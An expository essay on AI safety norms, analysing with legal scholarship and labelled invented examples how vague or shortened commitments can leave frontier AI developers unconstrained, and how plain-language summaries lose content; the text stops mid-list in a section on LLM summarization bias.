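# How much technical detail a safety norm can drop before it stops constraining anything

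## Safety norms for AI and the parts they are made of

A safety norm for artificial intelligence is any statement of what an organisation must do, should do or promises to do to keep its AI systems from causing serious harm. The bound party is the organisation whose conduct the norm limits. Some norms fit into one sentence that anybody can understand, while others fill a volume with test procedures. Short norms are attractive, but once a norm has lost enough detail, a company may be able to comply by doing only what it would have done anyway.

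Most recent AI safety norms concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The worry is that these tasks include dangerous ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which lists the threats that companies name most often: help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

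### The kinds of document

Principles are the simplest kind of safety norm. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure." The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* is based on five principles addressed to existing regulators, so they affect developers only indirectly.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's voluntary *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is also voluntary, although it exists to help companies comply with a law. Its signatories agree to "define appropriate systemic risk tiers" (graded levels of danger from a model) that, among other conditions, "are measurable".

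A safety framework sets out how one company will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025. They usually consist of if-then commitments, such as a commitment to add security and monitoring if a model can help novices make a biological weapon. One of OpenAI's commitments begins "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" but allows deployment once the associated risks "are sufficiently minimized".

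A model card is a document that a company publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. It mostly reports facts, and it becomes part of a norm when another document requires it.

Laws bind a company whether or not it agrees. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The last kind of norm is the technical standard, a detailed specification issued by a standards body. The name is confusing, so a separate explanation follows below.

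The Californian statute requires a company to have a framework, the company commits to tests in that framework, and it may report the results in a model card. One norm may therefore be spread across three documents, and a reader may need all of them to learn what the company has to do.

### The eight parts

A motorway speed limit of 70 miles per hour, an example from Schuett and colleagues, has every part that a complete norm needs. The bound party is the driver. The trigger, the condition that makes the norm apply, is being on a motorway. The required act is to limit speed, and the threshold, the level at which conduct passes or fails, is 70 miles per hour. The test method is a speed camera, and the evidence is its reading. If the driver disputes the reading, the judge is a court. The consequence is a fine.

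A speed limit sign shows only the number. This is about as short as a norm can get, but nothing is lost, because statutes, equipment and courts supply the other seven parts.

Political scientists break norms down more formally with the Institutional Grammar, which goes back to work by Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom in the 1990s. *Institutional Grammar 2.0 Codebook* (Frantz and Siddiki, 2020) gives the current version. A statement that regulates conduct can have six components: a responsible actor, an action, a context, a receiver of the action, a word such as "must" or "may", and an "or else". Only the first three are necessary. "The company tests its models before release" is a complete statement in the grammar, even though it has no "must" and no consequence for skipping the test. A grammatically complete norm may therefore constrain nobody, though this is not a defect in a tool for sorting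 policy texts.

Researchers adapt the grammar to their material. *Governance in Practice* (2026) reduces it to scope, privileges, obligations and the criteria for promoting or demoting members, and uses this shorter version to compare many open-source software projects.

Safety norms need to specify how compliance is judged, because most disputes about them concern whether a model or a precaution met the requirement. The eight-part list keeps the grammar's actor, action, context and "or else", and adds the threshold, test method, evidence and judge, which have no separate slots in the grammar.

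A clause from Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, which METR reprints, illustrates the list. Under the clause, once "evaluations demonstrate" that one of the company's frontier models has passed a Critical Capability Threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards".

| Part | Amazon's wording | What the clause settles |
|---|---|---|
| Bound party | "the development team" | Stated, as a team inside the company |
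| Trigger | a frontier model has crossed a Critical Capability Threshold | Stated; the definition is elsewhere in the framework |
| Required act | "apply appropriate safeguards" | Stated, but with no particular safeguard |
| Threshold | "appropriate" | No level at which safeguards pass or fail |
| Test method | "evaluations" | Named, with no procedure |
| Evidence | none | Left out |
| Judge | none | Left out |
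| Consequence | none | Left out |

Amazon uses "threshold" mainly to mean a trigger, a level of model ability at which a duty begins. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* uses the word in the same way, for pre-defined points above which a developer needs further precautions. How good the safeguards must be is a separate threshold that depends on the word "appropriate", and because the clause names no judge, Amazon decides what that means.

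This is only one sentence of Amazon's framework. METR also finds passages in the framework on drawing out a model's full abilities during tests, how often to test, halting deployment, and accountability, and these may supply some of the missing details. A detail missing from one clause counts as a gap only if it can't be found elsewhere.

Article 51 of the EU AI Act sets an exact trigger but imposes no duty itself. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Frantz and Siddiki would class it as a constitutive statement, one that creates a category instead of regulating conduct. Other articles require the developer to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, and report serious incidents.

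Counting arithmetic operations is an indirect way to pick out dangerous models because, as Schuett and colleagues point out, computing power is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. Their reason for using it anyway is that developers have to know whether a norm applies to them before they can follow it, and capabilities can emerge unpredictably during training. A computing threshold works as a first filter, and a closer risk assessment is then used to decide what else the developer must do. Experts in the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) disagreed about how much to rely on such thresholds. Some valued a figure that is easy to measure and that outsiders can verify, while others objected that companies can game it and that it can soon stop working. They widely agreed that it should not be the only basis for deciding whether a system poses unacceptable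 risk.

### Rules, broad standards and technical standards

A rule, such as "do not exceed 70 miles per hour", specifies in advance what to do in which circumstances. A broad standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", names a goal or a quality and leaves its application to later judgement. Schuett and colleagues use "principle" to mean roughly the same thing as a broad standard. They treat rules and principles as ends of a spectrum, and each requirement can fall at a different point on it.

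*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis of law, distinguishes rules from broad standards by when they get their content. A rule gets its content before people act, while a broad standard gets it afterwards, when an adjudicator applies it to what they did. Kaplow treats how detailed a law is as a separate question. A 70 mph speed limit is a simple rule, and a schedule of limits by vehicle, road and weather is a complicated one. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a simple broad standard, but it becomes complicated if the court must weigh visibility, traffic, load and the state of the tyres. A drafter can therefore make a norm much shorter without making it vaguer, although short norms are often vague too.

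Older fields have used both detailed rules and broad principles. The US manual on laboratory biosafety, on which the AI company Anthropic modelled its safety levels, covers details such as where to put handwashing sinks. Under British financial law, firms must show that treating customers fairly is central to their business. Schuett and colleagues recount that American nuclear regulators began with specific requirements and moved towards principles from the 1990s, after the requirements had failed to prevent major accidents such as Three Mile Island and people had still found them too burdensome.

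A technical standard is very different from a broad standard, despite the shared name. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2012) defines it as a technical specification that a recognised standardisation body has adopted for repeated use and "with which compliance is not compulsory". Such a specification can set out levels of quality, performance and safety, test methods, and procedures for assessing conformity. Amazon's clause leaves most of these blank. A court can enforce a broad standard, even though it is typically the vaguest text in a field. A technical standard is typically the most exact, but it binds nobody until a law, a contract or a customer requires it.

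Even small words have fixed meanings in these texts. ISO/IEC (2021), the joint drafting rules of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, reserves "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. A summary that replaces "shall" with "should" therefore changes a requirement into a recommendation.

### Why drafters simplify

The usual reason for wording safety norms plainly is to help the public understand them. The UK government argued in its 2023 white paper on AI that without public trust the country would miss many of the technology's benefits. The public also needs to understand a norm to notice a breach. Specialists need plain wording too. ISO/IEC ask drafters for a style that is "likely to be readily understood", because readers differ in expertise and the text may well need translating.

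Norms also lose detail because drafters need agreement. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* found that experts disagreed about what companies should do after a threshold is breached. A drafter facing such a split can keep every signatory by writing "appropriate measures", whereas taking a side would lose some of them. When a full standard lacks support, or its subject is still under technical development, ISO and IEC can publish a lesser document called a Technical Specification. AI commitments have no such label. It is hard to tell from their wording how much of the vagueness comes from honest disagreement and how much from companies that want to avoid constraints, because both lead to terms like "appropriate".

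Exact figures go out of date quickly when technology changes fast. Microsoft defends its qualitative capability levels for this reason, citing "important flexibility across different models and contexts" while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing. The argument is fair, but a norm can be flexible without being vague. The EU AI Act, for example, sets an exact figure and lets the European Commission amend it.

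The last reason is cost. Someone has to work out what good conduct is before writing it down, and Kaplow observes that rules typically cost more to create, while broad standards cost more to interpret and apply. Leaving detail out of a norm shifts this work from the drafter to the bound party and the judge. For frontier AI this may be sensible, because developers know more than regulators about what is feasible, but it is also risky, because developers' incentives do not match the public interest. Schuett and colleagues assume both, so they recommend starting mostly with high-level principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and making the norms more specific over time.

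Their proposal at first drops much of the threshold and the test method but keeps the judge. Other drafters have made different cuts, and some have kept an exact number and dropped nearly everything around it. When a norm's text omits one of the eight parts, that part may still exist somewhere else, as the fine and the camera do for a roadside sign, or it may not exist at all. A reader of the short version can't tell which from the text.

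## How to test whether a norm rules anything out

One way to check whether a short norm keeps enough detail to constrain a company is to list the actions the company has the means to carry out and cross out those the norm forbids. An action counts as forbidden only if every defensible reading of the norm forbids it. A reading is defensible if an informed person could argue for it in good faith before a neutral judge. The crossed-out actions are the constraint the norm imposes.

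A vague norm can still rule out a lot. *Probabilistic Compliance* (Raskolnikov, 2017), an analysis of how people act under uncertain law, discusses an American tax benefit for companies that transfer "substantially all" of their assets. An imagined lawyer, pressed for a single number, estimates the threshold at 60 percent. The lawyer thinks it is probably between 50 and 70 percent and is almost certain it is between 40 and 80. The most favourable defensible reading is then about 40 percent, so a company that transfers 45 percent has a weak argument and one that transfers 10 percent has none.

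The definition uses the most favourable reading because companies have a reason to look for it. Raskolnikov suggests that lawyers often converge on a common interpretation of a new vague term, even without official guidance. Their clients then press them to accept less and less effort as sufficient, because effort costs money, so the accepted reading becomes more forgiving over time unless the government steps in. A regulator can counter this drift by clarifying the law or by repeating that it is still unclear. The argument is based on incentives, not measurement, but it should apply at least as strongly to a company that interprets its own promise.

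### Constraint, enforcement and trivial satisfaction

A norm can rule out conduct even if nobody enforces it. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour rules out driving at 90 even on a road without cameras. Enforcing the limit also requires detecting breaches and penalizing them. But if every possible plan meets a norm, even diligent inspectors who can impose huge fines will find nothing to punish.

Trivial satisfaction means meeting a norm without doing anything one would not have done anyway. The test for it has three steps:

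1. Write down what the company would do if the norm did not exist.
2. Take the defensible reading of the norm most favourable to the company.
3. Check whether the plan from step 1 complies on that reading. If it does, the company satisfies the norm trivially.

A plan can pass for two reasons. The norm may exclude nothing, so every plan passes, or it may exclude something this company doesn't want to do. A developer with no interest in selling models to weapons makers gives up nothing by promising not to, but the promise starts to matter if a weapons maker offers a large contract. The result of the test can therefore change if the company's plans change.

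Step 1 is the hardest for outsiders because only the company knows what it planned, and it may have dropped a release early when it saw the norm coming. A perfect compliance record therefore doesn't show whether the norm changed a great deal or nothing. To find out, an outsider needs dated evidence of the earlier plan, such as an old release schedule, or a comparison with similar companies that the norm does not cover.

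### An invented example: ten planned releases

In this invented example, a developer plans to release ten models, A to J, and would release them all if there were no norm. The norm requires the developer to send any model trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations to an independent laboratory. The laboratory gives the model a named test of 100 questions about dangerous pathogens and publishes the score. The developer may not release a model that answers more than 20 questions correctly, and a regulator fines the developer for breaking this rule. The norm also contains several pages of technical vocabulary and rules for formatting the test report.

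Models A to F exceed the computing trigger. A, B and C fail the test with scores of 45, 30 and 25, while D, E and F pass with scores below 20. The full norm therefore blocks three releases. The four smaller models, G to J, are not tested, although G would have failed with a score of 24.

The table shows what happens when a drafter changes one part and leaves the rest alone.

| Change to the norm | Releases blocked |
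|---|---|
| No change | 3 |
| Cut the jargon and the formatting rules | 3 |
| Replace the limit of 20 with "a score that the developer considers unacceptable" | 0 |
| Delete the trigger, so that every model takes the test | 4 |
| Replace the trigger with "models that the developer considers high-risk" | 0 |
| Let the developer run the test, following a fixed procedure | 3 |
| Let the developer run the test in its own way | 1 |
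| Delete the fine | 3 |

Cutting the jargon and the formatting rules may remove most of the text, but the same three models still fail.

Replacing the number barely shortens the norm and removes the whole constraint, because the developer can consider a score of 45 acceptable. The constraint disappears because the change both drops the number and lets the developer decide. If the laboratory decided which scores were unacceptable, the norm would block between zero and six of the releases, probably including model A.

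Deleting the trigger, by contrast, makes the norm both shorter and stricter. The norm then catches model G as well, but the developer has to pay for ten tests instead of six. Letting the developer choose which models are high-risk makes the norm looser, because the developer can leave out A, B and C.

Removing the outside judge weakens a norm less if the norm specifies the test procedure. Suppose the laboratory gives each model ten attempts at every question and counts the question as answered if any attempt succeeds. If the norm requires this procedure, it still excludes the same three releases when the developer runs the test, although no outsider would notice a false report. If the norm leaves the number of attempts open, the developer can allow just one. The scores of A, B and C might then fall to 28, 14 and 11, so that only A fails.

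Deleting the fine doesn't change what the norm forbids. It only makes a breach cheaper.

### Whether the norm excludes the right things

A count of blocked releases measures how much a norm excludes, but not whether it excludes the right things. A ban on every model whose name is a vowel would also block three of the ten releases (A, E and I). Everyone would understand the ban, but it would block E, which passes the test, and wrongly allow B and C.

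In *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983), the law professor Colin Diver distinguishes three properties a good rule needs. A rule is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that everyone in the relevant community accepts. It is accessible if people can apply it to real situations without too much difficulty. It is congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

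His example is a rule about when airline pilots must stop flying. The aim is to retire pilots once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of replacing them. Diver compares three versions:

- No one may fly a commercial airplane after their sixtieth birthday.
- No one may fly a commercial airplane if they pose "an unreasonable risk of an accident".
- No one may fly a commercial airplane if they fall into a category listed in a set of tables, which combine age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and many other variables.

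The age limit is very transparent, but it grounds many safe pilots and may let some dangerous ones keep flying. The version about unreasonable risk seems closest to the aim, but people will interpret it very differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately and leave little to argue about, but applying them takes a lot of work.

Diver warns against using a norm's length to judge its accessibility, meaning how easy it is to follow. The rule about unreasonable risk is short and seems to require only one judgement, but making that judgement properly may take as many inquiries as working through the tables.

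Combining the versions does not remove the problem. A drafter could keep the age limit and exempt some older pilots, but would then have to define the exemption. Exempting those who are "reasonably healthy" is vague, while exempting those "able to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes" is clear but has little to do with flying. Adding factors such as age, skill and alertness to the vague version also helps little, because it leaves open what they mean and how much each one counts.

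Transparency matters most to whether a norm constrains a company. When readers agree on what the words mean, the defensible reading most favourable to the company is close to all the others, so the company gains little by choosing it. Shortening a norm for the public is usually meant to make it more accessible, but it can also make the norm less transparent, as when "unacceptable" replaces a limit of 20 correct answers.

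There is a reasonable case for accepting some vagueness. Diver argues that licensing rules tend to be less transparent than prohibitions because officials must predict complicated future effects, which is hard to do with simple criteria. Deciding whether to release an AI model involves similar predictions. But Diver assumes that a licensing official makes the decision, whereas a company applying its own safety framework is both the applicant and the official.

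### When detail is worth its cost

Kaplow's point that rules take more work to write but less to apply helps show when precision is worth the effort. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas under a broad standard they have to guess.

Detail is a better investment for norms that people apply often. Suppose that working out an exact threshold costs $2 million more than writing "reasonable", but saves $50,000 in advice and argument each time somebody applies the norm. The extra work pays for itself after forty uses. Diver found a similar pattern when he compared how four American agencies set penalties. The mine safety agency had the most cases and the most transparent penalty standard.

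American tax law shows how much work it can take to make a rule precise. Congress imposed harsh tax rules on companies that moved their legal home abroad, but exempted those with "substantial business activities" in the new country. Raskolnikov recounts that officials needed ten years and three attempts to interpret the phrase. They first tried a list of factors, with examples and a safe harbour (a level of activity that was certain to qualify), then a list of factors with no explanation, and finally a rule that required 25 percent of the company's employees, pay, assets and income to be in the new country.

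Frontier developers release few models, so savings on legal advice might never cover the cost of setting an exact threshold. The harm from a mistaken release may be a better reason to set one. If a court decides only after a disaster what testing would have been reasonable, punishing the developer cannot undo the disaster.

Diver adds that transparent rules are better when violations are easy to hide, as with unsafe transport of hazardous chemicals, but that vaguer wording like "unreasonable risk" is better when many drafters have to agree. Both conditions apply to international commitments on AI, because a developer can hide a poor test result and many governments and companies have to accept the text.

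### When a vague norm produces more care

A vague norm can produce as much care as a precise one, or more. In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), Richard Craswell and John Calfee analysed how firms respond when they don't know exactly what a court will require. They found that uncertainty encourages firms to take less care, because a careless firm might escape liability, but also to take more, because each additional precaution improves a firm's chance of escaping it. The argument also appears in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985).

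An invented example shows how the two effects work against each other. A firm chooses a level of care x, from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum), at a cost of 10x. If it falls short of the requirement, it faces an expected penalty K, the fine multiplied by the chance of detection. The firm chooses the level of care with the lowest expected total cost.

A precise norm requires a care level of x = 0.6. Taking some care but less than 0.6 costs money and still violates the norm, so the firm has only two sensible choices: take no care and expect to pay K, or take 0.6 and pay 6. It complies if K is greater than 6.

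A vague norm requires "reasonable care". The firm thinks that a court will set the required level anywhere between 0.2 and 1.0, with equal chance, so the average is also 0.6. Below 0.2 the firm is certain to fail. From 0.2 upwards, its chance of failing is

(1 − x) / 0.8

and its expected total cost is

10x + K(1 − x) / 0.8 = 1.25K + (10 − 1.25K)x.

This is a straight line. If K is less than 8, the line rises, so extra care costs more than it saves. If K is greater than 8, the line falls, and the best point on it is x = 1, where the firm pays 10 and cannot fail. A firm that takes no care expects to pay K, so full care is cheaper than no care only if K is greater than 10. The two thresholds differ because the first 0.2 of care costs 2 but doesn't reduce the chance of failing.

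| Expected penalty K (also the cost of no care) | Cost of 0.6, precise norm | Cost of 0.6, vague norm | Cost of 1.0, vague norm | Care chosen, precise norm | Care chosen, vague norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 8.5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 6 | 10 | 10 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 10 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

With a penalty of 5, neither norm leads the firm to take any care, and with a penalty of 8, only the precise norm does. With a penalty of 12, the firm takes more care under the vague norm than under the precise one, because it wants to be certain of avoiding the penalty. Which case applies to a real AI developer depends on the fines in actual laws and the chance of detection.

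How vague the norm is also matters. Suppose the penalty is still 8, but the firm expects a requirement between 0.5 and 0.7. Care of 0.7 guarantees compliance and costs 7, which is less than the penalty, so the firm takes more care than the precise norm would require. It continues to do so as the range widens, until the upper end reaches 0.8. Beyond that point, guaranteeing compliance costs more than the penalty, and the firm takes no care.

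Hoeppner and Lyhs (2016), in *Behavior Under Vague Standards*, found a similar pattern in a laboratory experiment that varied how unpredictable a threshold was. A little variability made participants more cautious than was efficient, while greater variability eventually made them less cautious. Even minimal variability made individual behaviour erratic. The experiment supports the general shape of the theory, although a company with lawyers may respond differently from a person in a laboratory.

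The form of the penalty also affects the result. The invented firm pays the same amount however narrowly it fails. Calfee and Craswell consider another rule, under which a violator pays only for the harm beyond what the norm permits. A narrow failure then costs almost nothing, so the firm has no reason to add a safety margin, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

Raskolnikov objects that this approach compares conduct with a socially optimal level, which nobody knows for many real laws. *Probabilistic Compliance* instead measures compliance by the probability that the authorities would find the conduct lawful. Greater certainty generally raised that probability in simulations, including a rerun of Craswell and Calfee's, though Raskolnikov acknowledges that simulations are not a proof. The invented case fits this finding, since the precise norm raises the probability of compliance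 from zero to one at a penalty of 8, and the two norms give the same probability at 5 and 12.

The case also shows a limit of the constraint test. On the reading most favourable to the firm, the vague norm excludes only care below 0.2, yet with a penalty of 12 the firm chooses 1.0, because a court will choose the reading and may not choose the favourable one. When a vague norm has an outside judge and a serious penalty, the test therefore gives only a minimum for how much the norm constrains the firm. If the firm itself decides what "reasonable care" means, it cannot fail at any level of care. Its total cost is then 10x, so it takes no care however large the fine.

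A firm that expects an outside judge has a reason to prefer precision. In the invented case, it pays 6 under the precise norm. Under the vague one, it pays 8 if the penalty is 8 and 10 if the penalty is 12. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* similarly finds that greater legal uncertainty makes risk-neutral people worse off if larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement or bring heavier sanctions. Raskolnikov notes that sophisticated firms do press regulators to clarify vague terms. An AI company that argues for vague wording may expect to do the interpreting itself, or it may fear that drafters would choose the wrong number.

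### Publicity and shared understanding

Defenders of vague norms can object that norms don't work only through courts and fines. If a company publicly promises not to release "unacceptable" models, its employees can cite the promise in internal arguments, and journalists can ask about it after a bad release. The promise scores zero on the constraint test, but it may still change how the company behaves.

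The model of care can accommodate this serious objection. Bad publicity is a kind of penalty, and the public decides for itself what counts as unacceptable, so the public can be the outside judge that the text lacks. This works only if outsiders can see the test results and agree at least roughly on which ones are bad.

Professionals may also share an understanding that makes vague words precise. Diver points out that if everyone in aviation understood "unreasonable risk" to mean "older than 60", the vague rule would be as transparent as an explicit age limit. He also expects government agencies to manage with less precise rules for their own staff, because they select, train and supervise the people who apply them. Nursing-home inspectors might also develop such a shared understanding. People working on frontier AI may not have one yet, given how much experts disagree about what companies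 should do after a model crosses a threshold.

Diver proposes testing for shared understanding by giving a random sample of a rule's audience a set of hypothetical cases and asking them to apply the rule. Agreement among respondents would measure transparency, agreement with the rulemaker's intended answers would measure congruence, and the time respondents took would measure accessibility. He considers these measures expensive and imperfect.

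For the invented release norm, researchers could show the ten models' results to assessors from the developer, its competitors, regulators and universities, and ask which models are "unacceptable". This would measure the norm's inter-rater reliability, which is how far independent assessors agree on the same case. If nearly all of them named A, B and C, the word would rule out the same models as the number. The developer's own staff would have to agree too, and the researchers would have to repeat the test later because, if Raskolnikov's argument is right, interpretations will become more forgiving under pressure from clients. Even high agreement would not be enough if the assessors found every model acceptable.

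Showing that publicity has an effect would require evidence that it changed a company's plans. A good case would be a company that scheduled a release, faced criticism that cited its promise, and then delayed the release or added a safeguard, while similar companies without such a promise went ahead. A company's statement that it takes its promise seriously is much weaker evidence, because a company that changed nothing could say the same.

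## Plainer wording and lost content

An editor could cut the jargon from the invented release norm, or replace its numerical limit with the developer's own judgement, and call either change simplification. Cutting jargon, like shortening sentences, changes only the language. Replacing the limit removes content, as would dropping a condition, an exception or an admission of doubt. Research on contracts suggests that drafters can make a text much simpler by changing the language before they need to remove any content.

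### Changing only the language

Legal texts are hard to read partly because drafters insert long definitions in the middle of sentences, a structure that linguists call centre-embedding. Cosmos' *Even lawyers hate reading “legalese”* gives an example from a severance contract. In the original, the company must reduce an employee's cash severance if any of its payments would be subject to excise tax, but a long bracket defining "Total Payments" interrupts the sentence. The plainer version finishes the main sentence and then gives the definition in two more. It keeps all the content and is slightly longer, at 51 words instead of 47.

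The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Frank Mollica and Edward Gibson first tested plainer rewrites of legal text on 184 people without legal training. In 2023 they published two preregistered experiments with American lawyers to find out why lawyers write in such complicated language. Of the five possible explanations they considered, the most important for safety norms is that legal content is too complicated to express in simpler language.

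In the first experiment, 105 lawyers read contract excerpts and answered questions about them. The researchers had written each excerpt in legalese and in a simplified version with the same meaning, and Big Think puts the number of pairs at twelve. Transblawg's *Even lawyers do not like legalese* (2023) notes that no participant saw both versions of the same passage. The lawyers understood the simplified excerpts better and remembered more of them. MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* reports that they recalled about 45 percent of the legalese and more than 50 percent of the simplified text. People without legal training had recalled about 38 percent of the legalese and between 45 and 50 percent of the simplified text. Untrained readers therefore remembered at least as much of the simplified text as lawyers did of the legalese, although both groups still forgot about half of what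 they read.

In the second experiment, another 102 lawyers rated the simplified excerpts as better written than the originals, more likely to be signed by a client, and just as enforceable. If complicated wording carried content that plain wording could not, the lawyers should have rated the simplified versions less enforceable.

In *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, on Adams Drafting, Ken Adams, who wrote a manual on contract drafting, objects to this use of the enforceability ratings. If two extracts mean the same thing and the first raises no problem of enforceability, the second can't raise one either, so Adams compares the question to asking people whether the earth is flat. Each lawyer also saw only one version, so none could compare the two for lost content. The equal ratings are therefore weak evidence that a rewrite preserves meaning, since the researchers had designed the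 two versions to mean the same thing.

Adams also doubts that the extracts resemble ordinary contracts. One used "inter se", which appeared in only 21 of the contracts that companies filed with the American securities regulator over 60 days. "Scienter" appeared in 13, whereas "negligence" appeared in 3,742. Lawyers may have rejected the legalese because it was very strange even for legal writing.

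For safety norms, a more important omission is the wording that lawyers dispute. Adams mentions "time of the essence", "indemnify and hold harmless" and promises to use certain "efforts". Many lawyers believe such phrases have specific legal effects and would hesitate to give them up. The experiment could hardly have included them, because simplifying them would arguably have changed the meaning. Terms like "appropriate safeguards" and "reasonable care" create the same difficulty. An editor can safely break up the sentence around "appropriate", but any substitute for the word may change how much the norm requires.

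Lawyers' ratings also can't show how courts would read a simplified contract. Jeremy Telman, a law professor interviewed for Scientific American's *Even Lawyers Don't Understand Legalese, New Study Shows*, points out that courts may already have interpreted the old wording, so changing it is a gamble. Martínez replies that a bulletproof clause might never have reached a court. Telman's argument is reasonable for a contract clause with decades of case law behind it, but it gives AI companies little reason to keep obscure wording they wrote recently.

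Later experiments give another reason to think that much legal complexity carries no content. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Legal Complexity* (Martínez, 2024) found that people wrote more convoluted prose when asked for an official law than for an unofficial legal text of equal conceptual difficulty. Their writing was no more convoluted when they edited an existing document than when they started from scratch, which counts against one version of the idea that legalese builds up through copying and amendment. In *Even laypeople use legalese*, Martínez, Mollica and Gibson propose the "magic spell" hypothesis, that writers use strange language to signal a text's authority. An editor can remove such a signal without changing the duties the text imposes.

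### Simplexity: when the summary is simpler than the law

In American tax guidance, officials write plainly about rules that remain complicated. The Plain Writing Act of 2010 requires federal agencies to write to the public in clear language, but it doesn't simplify the underlying law. In *Simplexity*, Blank and Osofsky (2017) use the title word for clear and simple explanations of law that neither reduce the law's complexity nor draw attention to it. They found three types of simplexity in the publications of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

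In the first type, the agency presents contested law as settled. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the IRS used an online FAQ to explain the relief payments Congress had created. Blank and Osofsky recount in *The Inequity of Informal Guidance* that critics disputed the answers about payments to prisoners and to the spouses of people who had recently died. Someone who read only the FAQ could not have known about the dispute.

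The second type adds an official gloss, a test that the law itself does not contain. *Smart Takes* (Osofsky, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a pizza shop owner who pays $6,000 to repair plumbing after a flood, about twice the shop's usual annual plumbing bill. The owner can't simply deduct the cost if it was an "improvement". The IRS says in a publication that improvements "are generally major expenditures" and lists new plumbing as an example, so the owner may well decide against the deduction. But the governing regulations contain no test of "major expenditure", and some of their examples suggest the owner may be allowed to deduct the cost.

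The third type leaves out exceptions. The regulation on improvements begins by citing three provisions that limit the general rule. The plain passage that Osofsky quotes from the publication mentions none of them. Readers can infer from the word "generally" that exceptions may exist, but not whether one applies to them.

Some of these simplifications favour the government and others favour taxpayers, but people who read only the plain version are at a disadvantage either way. If a simplification favours the government, they are likely to follow it and pay more than they owe, while wealthier taxpayers can hire an adviser to find a better position in the regulations. If it favours taxpayers, the IRS can still contradict it during an audit. Readers who relied on it then have almost no protection against penalties, whereas taxpayers who take a reasonable position based on the formal law usually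 have some. Osofsky found that the simplified statements had also spread to training materials for tax professionals and to widely used tax software.

The IRS's main guide for individuals, which runs to 138 pages, warns readers that it does not "cover every situation". Readers cannot tell from this general notice which sentences are unreliable. Osofsky proposes that the agency flag its own simplifications and that an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, review the flags. *Simplicity Lost* (Blank and Osofsky, 2022) considers the more ambitious remedy of simplifying the law itself. Congress adopted measures for this in 1998, but the IRS and congressional staff stopped carrying out important parts of them in the early 2000s.

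An AI company creates a similar pair of texts when it publishes a plain summary alongside its safety framework. If the summary sounds stricter than the framework, the public may expect more protection than the company promised. If it sounds looser, a critic who reads only the summary may overlook a breach. The company could flag the differences more easily than the tax authority could, because it wrote both texts and knows what it left out.

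### Whether plainer texts change what readers do

Experiments with privacy notices give little support to the idea that plain wording lets the public act on what it reads. For *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures*, Ben-Shahar and Chilton (2016) hired a market research firm to run an online survey about risky sexual behaviour, which respondents believed would help researchers develop treatments for sexually transmitted diseases. Respondents saw either one of six versions of the same privacy policy or, in the control group, a blank screen. The versions ranged from one that followed all the recommended practices, such as clear titles, concrete examples and active language, to one that followed none.

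The alarming policy stated that the researchers would sell the data, give it to insurance companies and take few precautions with it. Yet the recommended practices had little or no effect on whether respondents understood the policy, what rights they expected to have, or how much they would reveal. Respondents were happy with the policy, and so were those who had seen a blank screen. Omri Ben-Shahar had already argued in a book that such disclosures are useless. Because readers might suspect a convenient result, the two researchers circulated a draft of the paper before collecting the data, according to University of Chicago Law School's *Bringing Data to the Privacy Debate*.

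Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler, whose work the same article covers, varied the content instead of the style. They showed 1,441 American users either vague or explicit excerpts from policies on Facebook's facial recognition and Google's automated analysis of email. Participants seem to have read the excerpts closely, but the level of detail made no measurable difference to their views. Many thought they had authorised practices they found highly intrusive, even when they had read wording that a judge considered too vague to authorise them. Strahilevitz suggests that lawyers focus on a policy's words, while other people read into it what they already believe about companies.

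These results do not contradict the recall experiments. Martínez and his co-authors tested people on passages they had been told to read, whereas people usually see a privacy notice while trying to do something else. Telman blames the length and number of online contracts more than their complexity, and cites a calculation that reading every website's privacy policy would take about 30 working days a year. The evidence on comprehension is also mixed. A British report by the Behavioural Insights Team cites earlier research in which better presentation did help consumers understand contract terms.

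A safety norm can probably change a company's behaviour without millions of attentive readers, if a few journalists, researchers or employees read it carefully and can show that the company broke it. Ben-Shahar (2017) was more pessimistic about simplified disclosures, telling the US Congress that they would change neither consumers' behaviour nor that of the companies collecting their data. The few careful readers of a safety norm need its numbers and conditions more than a friendly style. A drafter who cuts these details to reach the general public may lose them for the readers most likely to use them, and the public may not read the result anyway.

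### How AI-written summaries drop qualifications

Many readers now get their plain version from an AI model instead of the organisation that wrote the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, collected 4,900 summaries of scientific texts from ten models and checked whether the conclusions had become broader. They looked for three changes:

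- A statement about a specific group or quantity became a statement about a whole category.
- A past-tense result became a present-tense fact.
- A description of a result became a recommendation.

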